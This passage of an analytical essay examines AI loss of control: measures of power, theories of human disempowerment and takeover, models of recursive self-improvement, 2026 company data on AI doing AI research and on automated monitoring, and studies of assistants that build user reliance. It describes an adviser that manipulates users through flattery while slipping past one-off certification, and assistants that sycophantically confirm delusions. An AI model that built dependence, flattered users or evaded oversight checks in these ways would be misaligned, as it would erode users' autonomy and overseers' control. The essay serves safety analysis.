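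POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over many possible reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that can never leave its state gets that state's reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can either stay or move permanently to one other state, it can choose the better of the two, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If it can visit the other state but must return immediately each time, its POWER is between these two values, and equals 0.61 when γ is 1/2.

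The same calculation distinguishes two cases that have equal bits in the earlier example. Suppose the 1,024 outcomes are states that the woman's machine can reach in one step and then maintain. If she can give the machine any goal, her POWER is the average value of the largest of 1,024 random numbers, or about 0.999. If the machine will only ever deliver the outcome she ranked first on the day she hired it, her POWER is 0.5, the same as in a dead end. She gets 10 bits on that first day in both cases, and the difference matters only if she changes her mind. POWER is therefore useful for judging who can change the goal, but not much use for judging who is steering now.

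A person can also have high POWER and exert little optimization power, or the reverse. A recluse with a fortune has high POWER even if he does nothing with it, because the options are open to him. A poor woman who spends twenty years getting one bad law repealed may have very little POWER and still produce a result that scores many bits.

The formula has two limits that matter for judging a transfer. First, it depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER, so their claims about which states have more POWER hold for most sets of goals but not all. Second, the main definition assumes that the agent always acts optimally, though an appendix relaxes this. Someone who has forgotten how to use her options would score as high as someone who can use them all, so the basic formula would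 miss the woman's drop from 3 bits to 2.

### Setting and getting goals

In most writing on AI, "loss of control" means that people can no longer restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. It gives the example of a farmer who can't cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest.

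Under these conditions, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does. For the same reason, the sunrise scores 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Nobody controls an honest lottery either, because no one can win it reliably. The two approaches differ here, because a winning ticket with a chance of one in 14 million scores nearly 24 bits on Yudkowsky's measure as a single result.

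Chin and colleagues use *entity* for whoever sets the goal and *system* for whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. It can also be an AI, if its behavior is goal-directed enough. The two can overlap, since a teacher who sets a goal for a class is also part of the means of achieving it. For an entity to be in control, four requirements must hold:

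1. It can keep setting goals, and can reset or abandon them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
2. Its system has a working *control loop*, which means that the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again.
3. The system has *requisite variety*, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the surroundings produce.
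4. If the system has parts with goals of their own, those goals are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

A heater lacks requisite variety if it is too weak for a blizzard or measures the room's temperature only once a year. A powerful heater set never to run at full strength may also lack it, because requisite variety depends on what the system will do rather than what it could do. Alignment requires the goals of the parts to fit the goals of the whole only where the two interact. A delivery company does not care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practices after work. It does care whether he wants to arrive on time, and it may pay him a bonus for doing so.

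Together, the four requirements cover all three questions. Setting and resetting goals concerns who can change the goal. The control loop and requisite variety concern how well the system finds and carries out plans, and alignment concerns whose preferences its parts serve. But the answers always depend on which entity and level one considers. The company controls its deliveries while the driver controls the truck, and either can gain control without the other losing it. When software plans the drivers' routes, the company may gain control of its deliveries while the drivers lose control of their day, so people in general have neither kept control nor lost it.

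Handing over decisions can therefore *increase* someone's control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects and give people more effective control of their situation. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. This case corresponds to the 10-bit row of the table, and it depends heavily on the AI being aligned. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off that the table leaves out. A driver with more freedom can cope better with a closed road, but he also has more ways to work against the company. In the table, the machine's ranking stays the same however capable it is, but in practice the freedom that makes a machine useful may also make it harder to keep aligned.

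People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI. The court steers less well because it has more disturbances than it can handle, but no AI is running the court or trying to, and nothing else steers better as a result. This is another reason not to think of steering as a fixed amount.

A weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition of control is that a person could meet it by wanting less. They write f(g, s) = yes if an entity has a reasonable goal g and a system s that is very likely to achieve it. The entity is in control *of* g if the answer is yes for some system available to it. It is in control in general if it only ever sets goals and uses systems for which the answer is yes. After her skill lapses, the woman could still meet this general standard by aiming only for the best quarter of outcomes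 and reaching it every time, although she used to reach the best eighth. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, which covers part of the problem. But measuring how far her reach has shrunk still takes something like a count of bits.

### Three ways of being disempowered

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks what people would lose. The answer depends on which of two meanings "power" has. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to* is the ability to take a broad range of actions. A party under another's illegitimate power is necessarily worse off in that respect, but power-to can grow for everyone. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and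 able to do far more, and the patients who recover can do more too.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. The idea that one side's power must be the other side's loss fits illegitimate power-over. Combining the two to conclude that powerful machines must disempower people uses "power" in two different senses. A better argument must also show how the machines' gain would harm people. For instance, the machines might take land or materials that people need, or use what they have to gain power over people. Bales distinguishes three forms that the harm could take.

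*Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach also has power over the team, but that power is legitimate and does not disempower the players. On a stricter view, power is legitimate only if whoever holds it uses it for the benefit of the people under it. On a looser view, it is legitimate as long as those people benefit, even if that was not the aim. An AI that hired people at good wages purely to further its own goals might dominate them on the stricter view but not on the looser one.

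On the account of domination that Bales adopts, being able to control people is also enough to dominate them, even without giving an order. A servant who could overpower his master, and whom nothing would force to consider the master's interests, therefore dominates him even if he serves him perfectly for life. Bales concentrates on domination that machines actively exercise, because the mere potential for it would follow fairly directly from the assumption that they have become so powerful. Active domination is less certain, because the machines would have to be strong enough to compel people and yet still have something to gain from human labor or to fear from human resistance. Even then, trading with people might take fewer resources than compelling them.

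*Incapacitation* means that AI systems undermine people's capacity to build good lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. This doesn't require power over anyone. A machine that bought up all the farmland for solar panels could starve people without telling them what to do. People also don't have to be useful or threatening to the machines, so this danger could remain even if the machines became so powerful that they had no reason to dominate anyone.

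*Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilization, whether through democracy, a dictator's whims or any other process in which humans play a central part. Daily life could still go quite well. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and build a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilization in which people have no say. Bales grants that some would not call this disempowerment.

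Domination and disenfranchisement mainly concern one of the three questions, who can change the goal or end the arrangement. The arrangement governs what particular people do in domination, and where civilization as a whole is going in disenfranchisement. Incapacitation concerns who can find and carry out plans, since it leaves people unable to carry out their own. The remaining question, whose preferences the machines serve, does not define any of these conditions, but it can help decide whether the machines' power over people is legitimate.

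A civilization run by machines could therefore give people everything they want and still disenfranchise them completely. Bales also mentions that humanity might die out after leaving a plan for AI systems to carry out. In a sense people would still be directing civilization, but nobody would be left to change the plan.

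## When machines do the work of improving machines

The machines in the examples so far are only as capable as people make them. A navigation program finds better routes when its programmers improve it or give it better data. If machines also did this work, people would hand over some of their influence on what later machines can do.

### Natural selection, human minds and self-improving machines

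Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) placed this possibility in a history of optimizers. He thought Hanson was extending past growth curves to an economy with self-improving AI, and he wanted to explain why he would not do the same. He distinguished the *object level*, what an optimizer produces, from the *meta level*, the optimizer itself.

In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level and natural selection is on the meta level. Selection began by accident and takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. The genes it favors almost never change how selection works. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination were exceptions, and biologists structure histories of life around them.

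Brains are optimizers too, but for a long time they had little lasting effect. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. A beaver can build a dam but could not work out how to build a beehive. People can design an enormous range of things, and language and writing let each generation build on the work of the last. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But people have not redesigned their own brains, which have the same main parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky grants that science and writing change how people think, though he considers their effect on the brain comparatively shallow.

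A self-improving machine could rewrite even the part of itself that does the rewriting. In earlier history, products improved faster and faster while the optimizers that made them stayed nearly the same. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". Once an optimizer can improve itself, each improvement can help it find the next. The machine must first be capable enough to improve its own design, since a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain would make no progress.

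One reader objected that the brain does rewrite itself. Blind people can learn echolocation and use their visual cortex to read braille, and part of the hippocampus grows in taxi drivers. The boundary is therefore less clean than Yudkowsky suggests, although taxi drivers don't pass this growth on to their children. Another reader pointed out that a task may have a best possible algorithm. Programmers reduced the number of steps needed to sort n items from n² to about n log n, but that doesn't mean they can keep reducing it indefinitely.

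Yudkowsky anticipated a similar worry, that each equal step of improvement might take exponentially more work. He replied that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage, and later steps don't seem to have taken exponentially more time. This is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from a single lineage and doesn't show how hard the steps beyond human brains would be.

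In a related dialogue, *Surprised by Brains*, a skeptic who has seen only evolution doubts that brains will make much difference, because optimization takes millions of years. The skeptic is wrong because experience with one optimizer is a poor guide to the next. For the same reason, nobody can be confident that the next optimizer will be fast. Yudkowsky called his argument analogical and good at best for qualitative predictions.

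### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tries to say more about speed. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, led an online reading group on it, and her post *Superintelligence 6* (2014) gives his central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power here has Bostrom's meaning, which is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. If fifty engineers spend a year on a redesign that fails, they have supplied fifty person-years of optimization power but achieved roughly nothing by Yudkowsky's measure, which is in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If it doubles, the same effort achieves half as much.

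Recalcitrance depends on the method used to increase intelligence. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects steeply diminishing returns from using diet and public health to make people more intelligent. Organizations are also hard to improve, since a vast effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI could be much easier to improve. For example, a project might lack only one last insight, or its system might become far more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. The project could also buy many times more hardware.

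Bostrom expects effort to increase as well. Human-level AI would attract interest and investment, and would then start contributing to its own improvement. He concludes that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within minutes to days (a fast takeoff) or months to years (a moderate one), but he doesn't rule out a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

### Crossover in numbers

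The system's own contribution dominates after *crossover*, the point beyond which its improvement comes mainly from its own work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people supply 10 units of effort a year and the system supplies 0.1 times its level of intelligence, I. The system starts at I = 10 and so contributes 1 unit a year. Crossover is at I = 100, where both sides contribute 10. If R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's equation becomes

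dI/dt = (10 + 0.1 × I) / R.

The time this takes depends on what happens to R as the system improves. R starts at 1 in each row of the table, so the system initially gains 11 points a year.

| Recalcitrance | Years to crossover (I = 100) | Years to I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 6 | 23 |
| Rises with intelligence (I/10) | 30 | 760 |
| Falls with intelligence (10/I) | 1.7 | 2.3 |

With falling recalcitrance, I becomes infinite after 2.4 years. No real system can do that, so the equation would have to fail before then. With rising recalcitrance, progress slows throughout. The system gains 11 points a year at the start, 2 at crossover and 1.1 when it reaches 1,000, although by then it is doing 91% of the work. Crossover alone is therefore a poor guide to speed. It marks a change in who does most of the improving, and people could pass that point without noticing any acceleration.

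The shape of the growth also depends on how intelligence is measured. Bostrom gives no unit for it, and exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A claim that intelligence will "explode" is therefore informative only if the scale matters for some other reason, such as measuring how much research the system can do.

### Would a system ever supply most of its own inputs?

Grace did not think the argument for a fast takeoff held. Its most controversial step, she thought, was the claim that rapid progress before crossover would either produce explosive growth by itself or bring crossover close. In her example, Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the internet, or 0.5% of their working time. The improvement therefore saves them 0.05% of their time, and they make the next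 improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback could never matter, because even instant search would save them no more than the original 0.5%.

She also looked at renewable energy to check whether extra effort speeds up research at all. Government funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis and did not stay that high, but she saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and the technologies' progress. This was one example, and she had not investigated it further.

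The best reply to the Google example is that AI can do a much larger share of the work than a search engine can. Grace's account allows for this. If Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees did, making all those products 10% better might make the employees close to 10% more productive, and she would then say Google had reached crossover. Her doubt is therefore partly about how much of AI research AI does, which people can measure.

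The discussion under her post raised a separate problem with Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Commenters asked why a human-level system that reads very fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. One reader suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the internet at all, so that the ability arrives suddenly, but admitted that this doesn't explain why it would arrive suddenly. The doubters were largely right. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of internet text from the start, so the internet is not an untapped resource for a more capable system.

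### Limits on self-improvement

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) accepts Bostrom's equation but argues that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence eventually grows by a constant number of points a year. Benthall writes that Bostrom does not mention this possibility. According to Grace's summary, however, Bostrom does expect diminishing returns from several other ways of raising intelligence.

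Benthall then looks for a reason why recalcitrance would have to rise. He takes prediction as his test case, since getting better at almost anything involves predicting it better. His model is a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its *prior*) and adjusts these as data come in. It could try to improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never more than perfectly.
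- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It cannot intelligently improve its prior, which by definition is whatever it assumes before it has learned anything from data.
- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world outside.

Benthall concludes that a system could not improve much just by rewriting itself, and that people worried about AI should attend to policy on data access and storage. He concedes that his argument is not decisive.

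How much a limit on software improvement matters depends on how far away it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This shows that software had a great deal of room for improvement, but people made that progress with growing amounts of computing power, so it isn't evidence that a machine could do the same alone.

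Benthall's argument is stronger for hardware and data, which a system cannot produce by thinking, although its owner can buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback: progress in one area of research helps other areas, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. On this account, rising recalcitrance prevents an explosion only if it rises fast enough.

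The philosopher Toby Ord thinks infinite growth is harder to reach than such models suggest. He points to the *generation time*, the time from one improved system to the next. Unless it rapidly approaches zero, growth may be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite by a fixed date. This condition is hard to meet because companies need time to train models and build data centers.

### How much of the work AI does

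AI companies published much more about their own research in 2026, and most of their figures concern whether people or AI find the plans and carry them out. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The rest includes automatically generated files as well as code written by people.

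In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued from this figure that if the code is as good as before and no wordier, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that only Claude checked his math.

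Staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the assessment of risk from automated research in an earlier Anthropic report and recommended that the company's staff surveys use larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options. METR added that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion of very low catastrophic risk on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research and development in key areas.

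Machines already have a large advantage over people on narrow tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that a real training run would go 52 times faster.

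In September, Anthropic introduced an index that covers its research and development more broadly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale, developed by the research organization Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Work that Claude "led" is at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

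"Leads" therefore means something weaker than in ordinary speech, where a leader usually chooses the goal. Campbell (2026) sensibly keeps the word in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* makes the claim sound stronger than the definition allows.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models may credit AI with too much of the work, or the records may leave out what people did in conversation. If the method stayed the same, such errors would matter less for the rise since February than for the 26% figure.

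OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities.

### Who chooses the goals and who can stop the work

The same companies report that people still choose what to work on. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0%, what the weak supervisor could do alone, to 100%, what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written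 the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next in a project. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models to propose the next step without seeing what followed. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's step and the researcher's. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

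Cunningham and colleagues cite the 64% as evidence for acceleration, but they don't mention that Anthropic selected moments when the person went wrong. On 127 other moments when the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is still informative because every model faced the same moments. But the test only covers choices within an investigation that someone else started, and a company could delegate all of those choices to models and still decide which investigations to run.

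The right to change a goal is of limited use to people who can't follow the work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterward and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic's staff can stop the agents, but they mostly rely on other machines to detect when they should. The figures don't show how often the monitors miss a problem.

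Code review is also shifting from people to machines. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The reviewer improves safety, but it also means that Claude now checks its own work.

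Very little of this evidence concerns whose preferences the work serves. The closest measure is the share of coding sessions in which Claude, again acting as the judge, found that Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a successful session shows only that one task went as intended. Even if every session that went into building the next model succeeded, that model could still pursue something its makers don't want.

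### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

None of these shares measures acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. They avoid the usual term, *recursive self-improvement*. According to a July 2026 note by METR, some people use that term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth. AI could match human researchers at the same cost without causing self-sustaining acceleration, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

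The loop they study has three links. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The effect of going once around the loop is the product of the strengths of the links:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that when better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve, the index rises by about seven points. In the past, the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that research effort has to triple for each tripling of efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. The seven new points must therefore triple research effort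 by themselves, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made them four times as productive by 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. At that rate, seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9, well short of three, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is rising faster than the machines' contribution can offset.

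This calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably added more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The calculation also leaves out the economic feedback that Davidson and colleagues model. Including it would make the threshold easier to reach.

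Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration could be brief. If one part of the training software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and the parts that AI can't improve then limit the overall speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly but leave the high ones to people. Experiments could also be a bottleneck, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for results. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

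The METR note, by two of the paper's authors, describes the evidence for each of these bottlenecks as not overwhelming, and therefore does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers would help to locate crossover, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to any input equals the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. The share spent on running AI researchers would therefore indicate how much of the effort, Bostrom's optimization power, comes from machines. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started near zero.

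The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000 per researcher. This is a substantial sum, but it could still be a small part of a budget that also covers salaries and experiments.

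## How individuals come to let machines decide

Outside the AI companies, people mostly hand over decisions by asking for advice. Even an AI that can only talk may end up making its user's decisions. She can always ignore its advice, but she may check it less and less as it proves useful, and the advice may also change what she wants.

### How the checking stops

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives an example similar to the driver's. Someone asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. Her goals are the same, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant, and it now finds the plan although she never decided that it should.

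Oberman's target is an old proposal in AI safety called *boxing*, which tries to make a powerful system safe by letting it do nothing except answer questions. Critics have long suspected that this fails because people act on the answers. Oberman turns the suspicion into a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Turner and colleagues used for their POWER formula. The state has two parts, the user's situation and the adviser's influence, ε. In each round the user does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Then the influence changes:

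new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth as less independent behavior remains. If every message has η = 0.1 and δ is 0.05, influence rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.185, and eventually levels off at two-thirds.

The user's power in this model is what she can *guarantee* herself, whatever the adviser says. Suppose that in each round she can do a hard task she values, worth 1, or an easy alternative, worth 0. Alone, she always does the hard task. If she follows advice 30% of the time, a hostile adviser could make her choose the easy alternative in 30% of rounds, so she can guarantee only 0.7 per round. With a kind adviser that always recommends the hard task, she still gets 1, but her guarantee is 0.7 because the adviser could change its recommendations.

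Oberman proves that more influence never raises this guarantee, whatever the user's goal, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the user might have done anyway. The model leaves out one common response to advice. For example, a driver may infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and then choose a third route.

### When building reliance pays

Now suppose the adviser maximizes its user's approval. It can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can send a message that builds dependence, such as flattery, which earns slightly less approval now. The model assumes that users who already rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly. Building reliance is therefore an investment, and whether it pays depends on the discount rate γ, which is higher for a more patient adviser. Oberman proves that it pays only if γ exceeds

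γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)),

where c is the approval given up and α is the extra approval that full reliance would bring.

With c and η both 0.1, α = 1 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.5. An adviser with γ = 0.45 only ever answers. At γ = 0.55, it spends two rounds building reliance, raising its influence to 0.19, then stops because there is too little left to gain. At γ = 0.99, it continues until its influence is about 0.99. The same reward can therefore produce an adviser that is harmless in short relationships but manipulative in long ones.

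In Oberman's most striking example, reliance grows more slowly (η = 0.01) and γ is 0.95. The adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. But by the model's formulas, the 16-round strategy includes only one reliance-building message, which raises influence from 0 to just 1%. If the relationship had no time limit, the adviser would send 64 such messages and reach 47%.

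These results come from mathematics and numerical checks, not from observing people. They also don't quite describe the driver. In the proof about incentives, a plain helpful answer doesn't build reliance, but the driver stopped checking because the answers were good. Influence could grow that way even if the adviser had no incentive to increase it.

### Why a check at launch can miss the effect

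Suppose a company tests an adviser on new users, who follow 5% of its advice. The test allows each message to redirect users only as much as the adviser's current influence over them. No single message can redirect more than 5% of their behavior, so the adviser passes. A year later they follow 60%. The limit has risen with the adviser's influence, so every message still passes, although the adviser now directs most of what they do. A stricter limit on each message would not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the user was going to do anyway.

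Oberman proves that no such certificate, if issued once and without regard to how long the relationship will last, can guarantee any limit on the eventual loss short of total loss. The result applies to one-off checks, and a company that measured reliance again after a year would see that it had risen.

Two other safeguards work better. A cap on influence, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how far the user's guarantee can fall. A reset that regularly returns influence to zero removes the incentive to build reliance, if it happens often enough. Neither reverses harm already done. Even with influence capped at 5%, a user whose adviser keeps recommending the same irreversible mistake has a 0.6% chance of avoiding it for 100 rounds.

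A cap also limits good advice, and a reset erases useful memory. It is also unclear how a company would carry out either safeguard. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting an assistant's memory doesn't make a driver start checking her route again. Neither safeguard restores skills she has lost through disuse.

### What real conversations look like

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

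One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three kinds of potential, and looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred.

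| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

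In the severe cases, users had usually asked for the help the AI gave them. Some repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". In cases involving users' beliefs, the AI more often agreed too eagerly with what they already suspected than invented something false. Most users who acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, showed no regret in the conversation.

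These rates are rough estimates. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The screening step also dropped slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but when the true rate is below one in 1,000, wrongly flagging even one harmless conversation in 2,000 would inflate the estimate considerably. The results also cover only Claude, and Claude models did the rating.

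### Users' ratings and the trend

To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But people who leave ratings are not typical users. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have left fewer ratings about such mistakes, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

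Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Ratings were well below average where users had evidently acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted a false belief, perhaps because someone who still holds the belief doesn't know that anything went wrong.

In Oberman's model, building reliance loses an adviser some approval, so only a patient adviser does it. But if people prefer the replies that build reliance, an adviser that optimizes only for its next rating also has reason to send them. These ratings are weak evidence of that preference, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

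Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are expected to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts, with AI help, to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and scored them with the model. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. Training with such a model would therefore neither strongly encourage disempowering replies nor reliably remove them.

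### Why deference alone is not disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't fit the person's own values. They deliberately don't count deference by itself, since children defer to their parents, patients defer to their doctors, and some adults freely choose relationships in which someone else has authority. Without this distinction, the study would treat a user who lets Claude choose a font much like one who lets it decide whether she should leave her husband.

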